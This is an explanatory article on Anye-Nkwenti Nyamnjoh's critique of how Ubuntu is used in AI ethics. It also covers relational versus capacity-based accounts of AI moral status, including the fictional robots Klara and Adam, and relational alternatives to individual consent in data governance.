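# Anye Nyamnjoh on African relational ethics and Western individualism in AI ethics

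## Nyamnjoh's work and the contrast it examines

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh is a political theorist at the University of Cape Town (UCT) who studies how scholars use African moral thought, especially the southern African tradition of Ubuntu, in the ethics of artificial intelligence. AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern AI systems. Much of it starts from the individual, such as a user with a right to privacy or a patient who agrees to the use of a medical record. Writers who draw on Ubuntu object that people live and flourish only with others, and that an ethics of separate individuals misses some of the harm AI does. Nyamnjoh accepts much of this objection but thinks that many who make it have yet to show what difference it makes.

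He came to the subject through politics, having done his doctorate in Politics and International Studies. In *Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh's thoughts at the end of his Cambridge PhD*, he recalls arriving in Cambridge from Cameroon by way of UCT, where he had studied up to his Master's degree. The EthicsLab's staff profile, *Dr Anye Nyamnjoh*, gives his interest as "the meaning of being African intellectually and ethically". He explored this in an earlier article, *Is decolonisation Africanisation?* (Nyamnjoh, 2023), which examines the tensions that arise when people define decolonising a university as making it more African, since that definition includes some people and excludes others. He is similarly wary of the label "African" in his later writing on AI.

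### The EthicsLab and its programme

Nyamnjoh is a senior research officer at the EthicsLab, a UCT research group under the bioethicist Jantina de Vries, and coordinates its research programme. In *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa*, Nyamnjoh (2025) writes that the programme aims to bring scholars, artists and practitioners together to work out how the African humanities can inform and change the ethics of new health technologies, in fields such as AI, neuroscience and genomics. Wellcome, the British health research foundation, funds the programme, which runs webinars, retreats and residencies and gives small grants. The EthicsLab's webinar series *Leveraging the African humanities* (2023) opened with the question of what it would mean to engage ethically with Africa as a source of knowledge as well as a place and an object of study.

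The programme's central idea is that ethics is "worldmaking". On this view, technologies help make the social and political world people live in, and ethicists have to ask what sort of world that is. A city that installs face-recognition cameras can find suspects faster, but its residents may become more hesitant to join protests, and it may develop a lasting dependence on the firm that runs the software. At a three-day retreat in October 2024, described in the lab's *Artificial Intelligence as Worldmaking* (2024), Nyamnjoh and other scholars from Africa and Latin America treated AI in this way, as a structure of institutions, values, interests, techniques and infrastructure. *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), the EthicsLab's account of a June 2025 webinar, questions safety frameworks that assume "a universal subject", because what is safe for some people may not be safe for others. In August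 2026, the lab co-hosted a retreat on who is responsible when AI causes harm, as recorded in its *Reimagining Responsibility in the Age of AI*.

This kind of work leads Nyamnjoh to ask about institutions and power, whereas a philosopher of mind would ask what is happening inside the machine.

### The terms of the contrast

Ubuntu is an ethical tradition often summed up in the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, people become fully persons through acts such as cooking for a bereaved neighbour. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* gives *botho* and *hunhu* as equivalent terms and treats Ubuntu as close to African communalism but not identical to it. *Classic Pro‐Choice Thought Experiments and African Communitarianism* counts an idea as African if it has long been salient among indigenous black people south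 of the Sahara, even if it is also found elsewhere, much as baseball is American although the Japanese play it too.

A being has moral status if its interests or treatment matter morally for its own sake. For example, kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a stone may annoy its owner but does not wrong the stone.

In most English-language philosophy, personhood is the high moral standing usually given to human beings; a farmer, for example, may sell a calf but not a child. Wareham uses the word in this sense in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* when asking whether an AI system could be a person. Many African philosophers also use it for a moral achievement that comes in degrees. Ifeanyi Menkiti, quoted in *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective*, called personhood "something at which individuals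 could fail". Kwame Gyekye disagreed, arguing that "a human person is a person whatever his age or social status" and that birth is enough. The two senses are distinct because a selfish adult can fall short of personhood in Menkiti's sense and still have the moral standing that forbids anyone from buying or selling them.

A capacity-based view makes moral status depend on a being's own properties, such as sentience (the ability to have experiences like pain), rationality or autonomy. On this view, a stray dog matters because it can suffer, and it would matter just as much if nobody had ever met it. A relational view makes moral status or obligation depend, wholly or partly, on relationships or on the ability to enter them. If a grandmother with advanced dementia no longer recognises anyone, a relational thinker can point to her place in the family as part of the reason the others owe her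 care. Menkiti wrote that the community defines the person, "not some static quality like rationality, will, or memory". The relational view had reached AI ethics by 2020. Wright (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, summarises a paper in which Mhlambi uses Ubuntu to argue that how people relate to one another, not their ability to reason, marks them as persons.

Individualism here means treating the separate person, with their own rights and choices, as the basic unit of ethics. A doctor who asks only the patient, and not the family, to agree to an operation follows an individualist rule. Individualism is about whose choices and claims ethics should be built around, whereas a capacity-based view is about what gives a being moral standing. Someone could believe that only sentient beings have moral status and also that a village should decide together what happens to its medical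 data.

The geographical labels are less reliable than the concepts. African philosophers disagree with one another, as Menkiti and Gyekye do, and Nyamnjoh treats feminist ethics as a relational approach alongside Ubuntu. A post on the anthropology blog CASTAC (2026) quotes de Vries's warning that dividing the world into African and Western, or modern and traditional, repeats "the same dualisms that drove the colonial conquest". De Vries draws there on the work of Francis Nyamnjoh, a different scholar with the same surname, who also attended the 2024 retreat. The contrast in this debate is therefore best read as one between relational and individualist ideas, with "African" and "Western" roughly indicating where their defenders have most often found them.

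### The main texts

Nyamnjoh has set out his position on AI in short pieces over about a year. In *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, he asks whether scholars are using Ubuntu to change how people think about AI or only to give existing ideas "a warmer cultural tone". In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a seminar for the philosophy department at Stellenbosch University on 22 October 2025, he warned that using Ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism, then proposed using it to shift power and question systemic inequities. In the December 2025 article on the EthicsLab programme, he presents ethics as worldmaking and invites others to join the work. In July 2026, he and the political theorist Scott Timcke published *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* in Africa Is a Country, which compares eight ways of picturing Africa's place in AI.

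Nyamnjoh's complaint about Ubuntu changes somewhat between the first of these works and the last. In July 2025 it is mostly about reasoning, because people cite Ubuntu and then analyse AI much as they would have anyway. A year later Ubuntu is one of the eight pictures, and he and Timcke worry that it can add a moral vocabulary "without redistributing authority over infrastructure, capital, or standards". The Stellenbosch abstract, whose subtitle describes a move from cultural representation to political resistance, falls between the two.

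### Endorsing relational ethics, criticising its use

In his July 2025 essay, Nyamnjoh calls the use of Ubuntu in AI ethics "both promising and precarious". He sees promise in Ubuntu's relational and communitarian approach to ethical life, which he describes as a "desperately needed alternative to individualistic and utilitarian frameworks". (Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall.) He considers its use precarious because of how people have gone about it.

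Nyamnjoh finds a recurring pattern in the literature. A typical text begins by listing ethical problems that AI raises, such as bias, loss of privacy, a lack of transparency, the exclusion of African voices, or data colonialism (the extraction of data from people and communities for the profit and control of others elsewhere). He calls these diagnoses crucial. The writer then presents Ubuntu, a philosophy of interdependence and communal values, as a counterpoint to the individualism behind the problems. At this point, in Nyamnjoh's words, "the discussion often stalls". The writer says that Ubuntu promotes care, solidarity, harmony and shared responsibility, but doesn't explain how those values would change the analysis of the problems or what anybody should decide differently.

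Suppose, for example, that an article reports that loan-screening software rejects too many rural customers. The author explains that Ubuntu values community and solidarity, and concludes that banks should test their software for bias and be open about how it works. The conclusion would stand without the paragraph on Ubuntu, because ordinary ideas of fairness and transparency are enough to support it. The relational idea would contribute to the argument if the author instead argued that a rural savings group should have a say in how the bank scores its members, because the bank judges each applicant partly by what it knows about the others.

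In the Afrika Techno Policy essay, Nyamnjoh argues that writers seldom explain how Ubuntu changes our understanding of unequal power in "datafication", the turning of people's lives into data. They also seldom derive different institutions or ways of governing from it. And they rarely show that it would deal with the political economy of AI (who owns the systems and who profits from them) in a way that sustainability, fairness or responsibility would not. He says they treat Ubuntu as "a general ethical orientation rather than a critical method".

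One could reply that every ethical framework starts out general. Fairness and transparency were also slogans until lawyers and engineers gave them tests and procedures, so it seems harsh to expect finished rules from a newer framework in AI ethics. This reply has some force against the demand for different institutions, but less against the comparison with fairness and responsibility, since a general framework can still lead to different conclusions from its rivals. Nyamnjoh also doesn't require a finished policy. A new account of what the wrong consists in is enough for him, even before anyone has worked out the remedy. He praises Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whose 2025 work uses Ubuntu to recast environmental damage from AI as a breach of obligations between peoples and generations, and he calls their reframing deep while noting that it is "light on procedural detail".

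Exceptions like this one support Nyamnjoh's hope that scholars can use Ubuntu to change an analysis. He thinks they have done this most fully on consent and privacy, where relational thinkers deny that each person's separate agreement can justify using data that also bears on others. He also credits African feminist work that criticizes both Ubuntu and patriarchal readings of it.

Nyamnjoh gives less evidence for the critical half of his argument. He refers to "many texts" but doesn't count them or give an example, so a reader cannot check how common the fault is or whether the worst cases come from scholarly articles or policy documents. His claim is the judgement of someone who knows the field, made in a blog essay, and probably deserves only the trust one gives to such a judgement. Others have raised related doubts. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, also examines how far Ubuntu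 helps to correct the Western-centred character of AI ethics. De Vries (2024), in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, objects to portrayals of Africa as a place with little theory, "where the only theory seemingly worth mentioning is relational ontology", the idea that beings exist through their relations. Nyamnjoh makes much the same point in the abstract of the Stellenbosch seminar, where he says that debates on AI often reduce Africa's contributions to a single invocation of Ubuntu. If they are right, this habit fails to advance the analysis of AI and makes the philosophy of a whole continent look like a single idea.

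### Nyamnjoh and the moral status of AI

Nyamnjoh has no worked-out position on whether an AI system could have moral status. In his writing on AI, he does not discuss sentience or rationality as grounds for moral status, or ask whether a machine could be a person. When he and Timcke write about persons in their Africa Is a Country essay, they mean human beings. They say that thinking with Ubuntu, at its best, raises the question of "what kind of human subject AI presupposes and produces". He comes closest to the topic in a research statement, the UCT Neuroscience Institute's *Dr Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh*, where he says that he wants African scholarship to inform concepts "like personhood, justice, and moral responsibility". But this is a plan for future work, and his view on the moral status of AI can't be deduced from it.

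The argument about moral status therefore has to come from other philosophers who work with the same tradition, and its conclusions should be attributed to them rather than to Nyamnjoh. Wareham argues that machines might count as persons even under an African account of personhood that seems to exclude them. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) use Ubuntu to assess the moral standing of robots in two novels. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to relational personhood when chatbots that "simulate but do not share in human social life" mediate relationships between people. These philosophers face the same question that Nyamnjoh puts to writers on AI ethics, which is whether a relational account gives a different answer about any machine or only a different reason for the answer a capacity-based account would give.

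## What gives a being moral status: its capacities or its relationships

In their Africa Is a Country essay, Nyamnjoh and Timcke describe the subject of Ubuntu ethics as the "person-in-community", someone who becomes who they are through solidarity and mutual recognition. This adds detail to their question about what kind of human being AI presupposes. For example, the makers of a companion app may picture a user with a private need for company that a product can meet. Someone who starts from the person-in-community would also ask about the user's relationships, such as the one with a sister who has stopped phoning. Other philosophers, not Nyamnjoh, have asked whether the app itself could have moral status.

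### The argument from capacities

A capacity-based argument can begin with suffering:

1. If a being can suffer, its life can go badly from its own point of view.
2. This gives everyone a reason, for that being's own sake, not to make it suffer.
3. Whether a being can suffer does not depend on who knows it or likes it.
4. It therefore has a moral status that does not depend on who knows it or likes it.

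The argument for basing moral status on capacities is most convincing in the case of people nobody cares about. Suppose a town shuns an orphan, and she grows up friendless. If moral status came from relationships, the townspeople could deprive her of it by refusing to have any with her. On a capacity-based view, she has moral status no matter how many of them deny it, and even a stranger passing through has obligations to her.

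But people have to choose which capacity counts, and they have often chosen badly. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, recall that people once used intellect, rationality and autonomy as tests of personhood to exclude women, non-white people, small children and people with cognitive impairments. A defender of such tests can answer that women and non-white people had these capacities all along, so the mistake was factual. That answer doesn't help someone with a severe cognitive impairment, who may lack them, which is a reason to prefer sentience as a less demanding test.

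Capacity theorists disagree about which capacities a machine would need for moral status. Utilitarians look for sentience, while Kantians, who base morality on reason, look for the ability to act on principles. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes agency, self-awareness and a grasp of what others think as necessary conditions for personhood, and finds the evidence on whether language models meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), many experts think sentience or consciousness may be necessary, or even sufficient, for natural personhood. Natural persons, such as human beings, have innate rights, whereas a company is a person only for legal convenience.

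Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, defend a demanding version of this view. They argue that a natural person needs a consciousness that is unified, lasts over time and includes experiences that feel good or bad, because this grounds the rights of human beings. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They think the swarm-like nature of frontier systems makes the problem worse, because when one model holds a million conversations at once, it is hard to say which of them, if any, is the person. Their test is for full personhood, and a lower status could require less. A system that felt brief, unconnected flashes of pain would fail the test, but a utilitarian would still have a reason to stop the pain.

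Moral status that doesn't depend on other people's approval also protects a being less in practice than in theory. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that any empirical test of whether an AI is conscious needs further interpretation, so the question will always be open to dispute. If they are right, an AI's treatment would depend on other people's approval even if its moral status did not. The orphan has less of this problem, since nobody seriously doubts that a child can suffer.

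### Menkiti on becoming a person

Menkiti argues that a newborn is not yet fully a person but becomes one gradually, by going through rites such as initiation at puberty and learning the community's rules. As evidence, he notes that speakers of many languages call a baby "it", and that African communities have mourned old people with more ceremony than young children. On his account, those who never join a community are "mere danglers to whom the description 'person' does not fully apply", a phrase quoted in Kai Horsthemke's *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*.

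Gyekye replied that mourning customs cannot show who is a person. Horsthemke raises the harder case of people whose disabilities will always prevent them from giving back to a community as Menkiti expects. Menkiti does count remembered ancestors as persons, but Horsthemke complains that Menkiti never explains exactly why.

Menkiti's account also has a gap as an argument about moral status. Even if nobody acquires a language or a conscience without other people, it doesn't follow that other people are the reason it is wrong to hurt someone. A woman may have acquired her conscience through her grandmother, but she still has it after her grandmother dies.

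Menkiti may not have been arguing about moral status at all. He treats personhood as a moral achievement, which Wareham calls perfectionist personhood to distinguish it from threshold personhood, or full moral status. President Kaunda of Zambia used the perfectionist sense when he called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", which confused his guests. As far as Wareham knows, nobody thinks that people must be persons in this sense to have basic rights. If that is all Menkiti meant by "person", he could accept the whole argument from suffering. Jecker and colleagues, however, read Gyekye and many other African philosophers as holding that an individual's moral status rises with moral excellence in relationships and falls with failure, and they rely on this view when they discuss robots.

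### Metz's capacity for relationships

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has developed a relational theory of moral status in the threshold sense. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) tries to explain some widespread judgements that he thinks rival theories explain badly. One is that a human being with a severe mental incapacity has a higher moral status than an animal with identical internal properties. A theory based only on internal properties cannot explain this difference in status. Metz instead considers how each of them can relate to people.

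On his theory, a being's moral status depends on how far it can take part in communal relationships with ordinary human beings. Wareham explains that it can do so as a subject or as an object. A subject thinks of itself and others as "we", works with them towards shared ends and cares how their lives go. An object is something that ordinary people could include in a "we", sympathise with, and help or harm. Beings that can be both have the highest status. A wild animal that people can care about, but that cannot return the care, has lower status, and a rock has none. A man with severe dementia may no longer be a subject, but he ranks above the animal because other people can identify with him much more readily.

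Metz therefore also relies on a capacity. A sailor alone on an island keeps his full moral status because he could still have companions. Flikschuh (2025) makes a related point in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, arguing that Metz derives the moral status of persons from "value-conferring properties" even though he says he refuses to base morality on metaphysics. The subtitle of *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, a paper on Metz's later book, calls the opposition "a contestable concept".

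Disagreement remains over what it takes to be an object of a relationship. If two animals have the same feelings, a utilitarian gives them the same status. Metz also considers how people are able to respond to them, so if human nature made it much easier to identify with dogs than with mice, dogs would have the higher status. Wareham asks whether friendly mammals would then outrank ugly or bad-tempered ones, and whether a person with a severe deformity would count for less. Metz says only large differences matter. This limits the problem without removing it, because a being's status would still depend partly on other people's psychology.

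### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei develop their own Ubuntu account using two fictional robots. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is an "artificial friend" to a sick girl, Josie. She also grows close to Josie's mother and boyfriend, and learns to imitate Josie in case the girl dies. Klara eventually concludes that the imitation would have failed, because what was special about Josie "was inside those who loved her". The shop that sold Klara also sold a more advanced model, but customers never came to like it.

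Adam, the android in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is brilliant and, according to the novel's version of Alan Turing, sentient. He lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda, who hope to adopt a boy named Mark. Adam discovers that Miranda once lied under oath to convict a man who had raped her closest friend. The friend had killed herself after the rape. Adam reports Miranda to the authorities and donates the money he has been earning for the couple. Charlie destroys Adam with a hammer, and Miranda goes to prison.

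| View | What a person needs | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, as Jecker and colleagues interpret it | Communing with others and pro-social virtues | Person | Not a person |
| Kantian | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Unclear | Person |
| Utilitarian | Sentience | Unclear | Person |

Klara qualifies for moral status because she can relate to people and does it well. Her intelligence counts in her favour only because it makes her a better friend. Adam fails, on this account, because he judges human life from outside, without mercy or loyalty towards the people closest to him. A Kantian would ask only whether he can reason about right and wrong, and a utilitarian only whether he can feel.

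Jecker and colleagues add that Adam was "not a mere object either", and that Charlie was wrong to attack him. They draw on the view of the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, that any being in a relationship with humans deserves some respect. People could still reprogram Adam, or even destroy him, if he became dangerous.

A relational account can therefore lead to a different conclusion about a machine, as well as a different reason for it. But relationships may not be the source of the difference. Charlie and Miranda later agree that Adam cared for them in his own way, so he was probably able to form ties. If he had this ability but used it badly, he might still count as a person under Metz's theory, because having the ability is enough. The verdict against Adam also depends on the claim that bad conduct lowers a being's moral status, which a relational thinker can reject.

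### Gordon's objections

In *The African Relational Account of Social Robots*, the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon (2022) rejects the verdict on Adam. He argues that Adam did the right thing, since lying is wrong from an impersonal standpoint, and that an Ubuntu framework that excludes Adam must be "deeply wrong". Gordon is inclined to think that robots like Adam would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future.

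Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *Two Steps Forward*, reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty and to stop a dangerous man, and that Adam deliberately ruined his family without talking it over with them. They now say that the man had killed Miranda's friend, although in their earlier paper the friend took her own life. The larger problem is that their reply is about whether Adam acted well, and people who act badly do not usually lose the standing that makes it wrong to kill them. Nor do people who act well and lose their families over it, such as a woman who reports her brother for fraud. Jecker and colleagues can defend her standing by quoting Gyekye, who wrote that a human being who is not a person is still "acknowledged as a human being, not as a beast or a tree". But that defence relies on her being human, regardless of her relationships.

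Gordon also argues that a machine's intelligence serves all its functions at once and is not restricted to one domain. Jecker and colleagues accept this description but think it does not affect their point that intelligence matters morally when it serves social life. They note that a chess computer may be highly intelligent without being a person.

His charge of speciesism, the arbitrary favouring of one's own species, is harder to answer. Jecker and colleagues imagine Klara-Q+, a robot better at relating to people than any human could be, and say that a rescuer should still save a human first, other things being equal, with exceptions for people like Hitler. Their reason is that being human connects us to other humans, and they say that aliens without this connection might reasonably choose differently. But in their first paper they rejected a defence based on special ties among humans,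 because it would also allow robots to put other robots first. They want robots to save humans first too, and a connection among humans gives robots no reason to do so, because robots do not share it.

### Shared and simulated social life

Wareham applies Metz's theory to AI systems and concludes that they could in principle be full persons. An AI could plausibly be an object of communal relationships, since audiences sympathise with film robots such as Chappie and some people already treat real robots as companions. The claim that an AI could also be a subject of them is more controversial. A critic can argue, following the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a program only simulates care because it follows rules for producing caring words without understanding them.

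Wareham replies that it is worse to deny moral status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't. Slavery, for example, was a far graver wrong than the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. But that reverence gave cats no political power, whereas the right to vote would give AI systems a great deal. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that people can copy AI systems, so AI votes would rapidly outweigh human ones. Wareham's comparison therefore supports modest protections, such as a rule against cruelty, better than it supports the full rights of a person.

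Wareham also doubts that anyone could build a convincing fake. The philosopher Mark Bedau estimates that an unthinking device that passed for human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe. This rules out a machine that looks up a stored answer to every possible remark, but language models learn patterns from human writing and compose new replies. They can sound caring without such a store, so sounding caring is weaker evidence of care than Wareham supposed in 2021.

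Xu (2025), in *An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI's Moral Status*, also requires an AI to be both a subject and an object of communion, but holds that different kinds of AI would have different degrees of moral status, depending on their communal capacities. A robot that learned to comfort a frightened patient would presumably rank above a spam filter. Xu argues that an AI can be a subject because it can behave morally and have moral dispositions.

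Naidoo also starts from Ubuntu but denies that a chatbot can be a bearer of it. Relationships in the Ubuntu sense involve mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability, and Naidoo thinks chatbots get people used to a one-sided substitute. A neighbour who gives bad advice, for example, may feel ashamed and still has to live beside the person they advised. Xu requires only moral behaviour and the disposition to it, whereas Naidoo also requires that the other party have something to lose. Someone who bases moral status on sentience could agree with much of this, since a being that can be hurt is vulnerable in the way Naidoo describes.

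Naidoo's relational starting point matters more for the human beings involved. Naidoo warns of a "relational apartheid" in which companies and services increasingly leave poorer people to deal with machines instead of humans. Suppose a public clinic replaces its counsellor with a chatbot that gives equally good advice, while private patients still see a human being. For Naidoo, the public patients have lost a relationship, whether or not the chatbot has any moral status. Someone who compared only the quality of the advice would find nothing unfair.

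### An isolated human being and a loved machine

If Menkiti's account were about moral status, the shunned orphan would lack full status, because she would be one of his danglers. Jecker and colleagues would seemingly have to say that she is not yet a person, though they would insist that people owe her concern as a human being. Metz can give her full status because she could share a life with others if they let her. His theory therefore gives the best relational answer to isolation, and it does so by relying on a capacity.

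The opposite difficulty arises when people love something that cannot feel. American soldiers in Iraq used robots called PackBots to defuse bombs. They awarded medals to damaged robots, organised missions to retrieve them and held funerals for them. Jecker and colleagues conclude that these machines were "not mere objects, like toasters", since they served their communities as honourably as soldiers. A capacity theorist can explain the funerals without giving the robots moral status, as ceremonies for the soldiers, who had lost something their lives depended on.

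Suppose a widower talks every evening to a chatbot that is patient and kind but feels nothing. On a sentience-based view, deleting it could wrong him but not the chatbot. Jecker and colleagues do not require sentience, so they could count the chatbot as a person if it had a close enough place in his family and acted well in that role. Metz would exclude it, because he holds that only sentient beings have moral status. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, argues that Metz's theory does not entail this restriction. If Coates is right, Metz needs another reason to exclude the chatbot, for example that nothing can harm or benefit it.

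The two sides give engineers different advice. Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little ability to host consciousness as possible, partly so that people can consistently deny them personhood. For Jecker and colleagues, a lack of feeling would not rule out personhood, since Klara could be a person without feeling anything. They advise designers to build robots that strengthen communities, and they blame part of the harm that social robots do on the aims of profit-seeking companies.

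*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) objects to relational accounts of *human* moral status, on which human beings matter because of the practices through which they come to respect one another. People often misjudge what they are relating to, and developers, who have a commercial reason to make artificial companions lovable, design social AI to trigger moral responses by imitating human interaction. Relational theorists therefore need some further ground for separating the relationships that confer moral status from those that only appear to. Capacity theorists have trouble too, since machines also display the traits they look for, but they can at least say that a display is misleading when the machine lacks the trait. A relational theorist who thinks a widower is wrong to attribute moral status to his chatbot, but a mother is right to attribute it to her newborn, has to point to something about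 the baby besides the mother's love. The obvious candidate is the baby's ability to feel.

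## Individual consent and shared responsibility for data

Nyamnjoh argues against individualism in most detail in the Afrika Techno Policy essay, where he asks what makes the use of people's data legitimate. He objects to what he calls the dominant liberal model of data governance, in which privacy is a person's right to control who can access their data, and consent is a single transaction that makes collecting it legitimate. For example, a hospital explains a study, the patient signs a form, and the researchers may then do whatever the form allows. The model assumes that well-informed people can choose freely how others use their data.

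Scholars reviewed in *Whose responsibility?* complain that global AI frameworks present privacy as a universal value, although it often comes from Western, individualistic thought about rights. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is right, and this idea of privacy is no longer only Western. In *The Ubuntu Way*, Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024) count formal data protection laws in at least 36 of Africa's 54 countries, and note that countries such as Kenya and Zambia emphasize consent. Nyamnjoh's argument is more useful than the complaint about origins because he tries to explain what the consent model gets wrong.

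### Three objections to the consent model

Nyamnjoh's argument has three premises, which he labels social, epistemic and political:

1. Data about one person also affects other people.
2. Knowledge comes from combining the data of many people, so producing it is a collective contribution.
3. The use of data often reinforces inequality.

Nyamnjoh concludes that people cannot fully exercise data rights on their own, and that their individual consent cannot justify moving data across borders when the consequences reach far beyond them.

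Suppose Amina, a patient at a public hospital, agrees to give her DNA to a foreign company that is training an AI system to predict kidney disease.

The social premise is about people like Amina's brother. Siblings share about half their DNA on average, so if she carries a dangerous variant, he may well carry it too, and an insurer who found out could charge him more. Even an individualist should find this troubling, because he hasn't consented and nobody is entitled to give away another person's privacy. But not every effect on other people gives them a say. A woman who sells her house cheaply may lower the value of the one next door, and she doesn't need her neighbour's permission. Nyamnjoh's conclusion therefore needs another premise about which effects give people a say. The brother has a good case for one, since a forecast of his illness is more like his own medical record than like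 a fall in house prices.

The epistemic premise is that the company learns almost nothing from Amina's DNA until it compares thousands of people with and without the disease. Her refusal is therefore less powerful than the form makes it seem, because the company could build the system without her and an insurer could still use it to assess her. It doesn't follow that the people who gave samples own the result. Everyone who speaks Swahili helps make the language that a dictionary records, but the publisher may still sell the dictionary. An argument for shared ownership needs a further principle, such as that people who jointly produce something valuable deserve part of the benefit.

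The political premise is about what happens afterwards. The company might sell its test at a price that only private clinics can pay, or insurers might raise premiums for everyone in Amina's district. Odero and colleagues cite a real system, used outside Africa to decide which seriously ill patients needed long-term care, that favoured white patients over others with the same medical problems. Getting every patient's consent would not have made that system fair. Still, a government could respond by regulating the price of the test or forbidding insurers to use genetic predictions, without giving any community control over the data.

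The premises make a strong case that individual consent is not enough. They don't show that anyone may do without it.

### Relational integrity and the data commons

Nyamnjoh proposes treating privacy as "relational integrity" instead of personal control. On this view, the ethical use of data depends on collective responsibility, oversight and mutual recognition, and people owe care to those they are linked to through data. In Amina's case, a board of patients, relatives and health workers might review the company's plans before the study and again whenever it wanted to use the DNA for something new. Her signature cannot govern new uses well, because nobody knows when she signs what the company will want in ten years.

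Nyamnjoh doesn't make clear how much individual consent would still matter. When he denies that data rights can be "fully exercised by individuals alone", he leaves room for consent as one condition among several. But he also describes a move "from individual control to collective ownership", and owners can usually decide without asking anyone else, so the collective might not need the individual's consent. His premises better support keeping consent as a condition. If the brother deserves a say because the DNA reveals something about him, Amina has a stronger claim because it reveals most about her.

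Odero and colleagues take the more modest position that community or group consent should complement existing research ethics. They argue that researchers should see each participant as part of a community, and that an individual's decision would sometimes "need the blessing of the community or its representatives". They also want the community's understanding of benefit and harm, rather than the researcher's, to guide the research. For instance, a village might consider itself harmed by a study that gave it a reputation for hereditary disease, even if no participant's name leaked.

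Nyamnjoh also mentions proposals for an Ubuntu data commons, in which people govern data through cooperation and care, as a shared resource rather than a commodity. One such proposal, *Fostering African Data Commons*, starts from the problem that companies outside Africa control most of the high-quality data that African developers need to train AI. It attributes this to privacy-centred regulation and contracts, because individuals in Africa "relinquish their personal information" by consenting. It would replace this system with one based on collective responsibility, so that a local supply of data could develop.

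A commons would not necessarily give Amina more privacy. Ten local start-ups might study her DNA where one foreign company did before, and more people could learn about her brother's risk. The country might gain a great deal from the research. But sharing the benefits of data and limiting who sees it are different aims, and appealing to Ubuntu doesn't settle which should come first when they conflict.

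Nyamnjoh thinks relational integrity also gives critics a better argument against data colonialism. He says that extraction thrives when companies can break data into individual pieces and trade them, with consent as "a contractual license to extract". Each transaction may look fair, since Amina gets a free check-up and the company gets a sample, but together they send a large part of a country's genetic data abroad without anyone having decided that this should happen. If separate agreements cannot justify the whole transfer, the company loses its usual defence. This follows from the earlier premises, but calling the transfer colonial requires further claims about history and power, because a company in Amina's own city could collect DNA on the same terms and her brother would have the same complaint.

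Nyamnjoh goes further and calls isolating data and removing it from context "the very conditions of possibility" for systems of extraction. This seems too strong, because colonial companies also got what they wanted from collective authorities. In 1888 Lobengula, the Ndebele king, signed a concession that gave agents of Cecil Rhodes the mineral rights in his kingdom, and he later said they had deceived him. A community board could sign an equally bad contract for everybody's DNA. Collective control protects people from extraction only if they can find out what their representatives are about to sign and can stop them.

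### Women, waste and ethical dumping

Nyamnjoh praises two more serious attempts to use Ubuntu, and cites both as "Mensah & van Wynsberghe (2025)". They are separate papers with different first authors, both published in *AI and Ethics*, according to the publication list in the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe*. Modestha Mensah, who works on feminist and African political philosophy, wrote *Sustainable AI meets Feminist African Ethics* with van Wynsberghe, an ethicist of technology. *Where are the missing values*, by J. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, is about bringing Ubuntu into African AI policy.

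In Nyamnjoh's account, the feminist paper is about African women who bear a disproportionate share of AI's social and environmental harms. Mines that supply minerals for hardware and sites that receive electronic waste often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural areas. Co-Liberative Computing's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, a reading circle's summary of the paper, adds health risks and unpaid labour to these harms. For example, if fumes from a dump make a child ill, the mother may lose part of her harvest while she nurses him, and a report on carbon emissions will not include that loss. Mensah and van Wynsberghe therefore treat sustainability as a matter of justice, and call for accountability within relationships and for repair.

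Their argument also applies to people whom the debate about consent leaves out. A woman who farms beside a waste site may never have given a company any data, so she has no consent form to sign. Better consent procedures for Amina would not help the farmer. EthicsLab's *Repair as Translation* (2025), a reflection on the anthropologist Samwel Moses Ntapanta's studies of repair and salvage, likewise observes that energy, minerals and waste remain marginal in frameworks concerned mainly with data and algorithms.

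In the policy paper, as Nyamnjoh describes it, J. Mensah and van Wynsberghe see environmental damage as a "cosmological transgression", a break in a spiritual order that joins living nature to ancestors, deities and future generations. This is in addition to the carbon emissions, unsustainable energy use and depletion of resources that writers on AI usually discuss. They reason similarly about ethical dumping, the practice of placing data extraction and digital waste sites in Africa because regulation there is weak. On the Ubuntu account, this is a failure of solidarity between regions, peoples and generations, whereas critics tend to describe it as a failure to obtain consent or follow rules.

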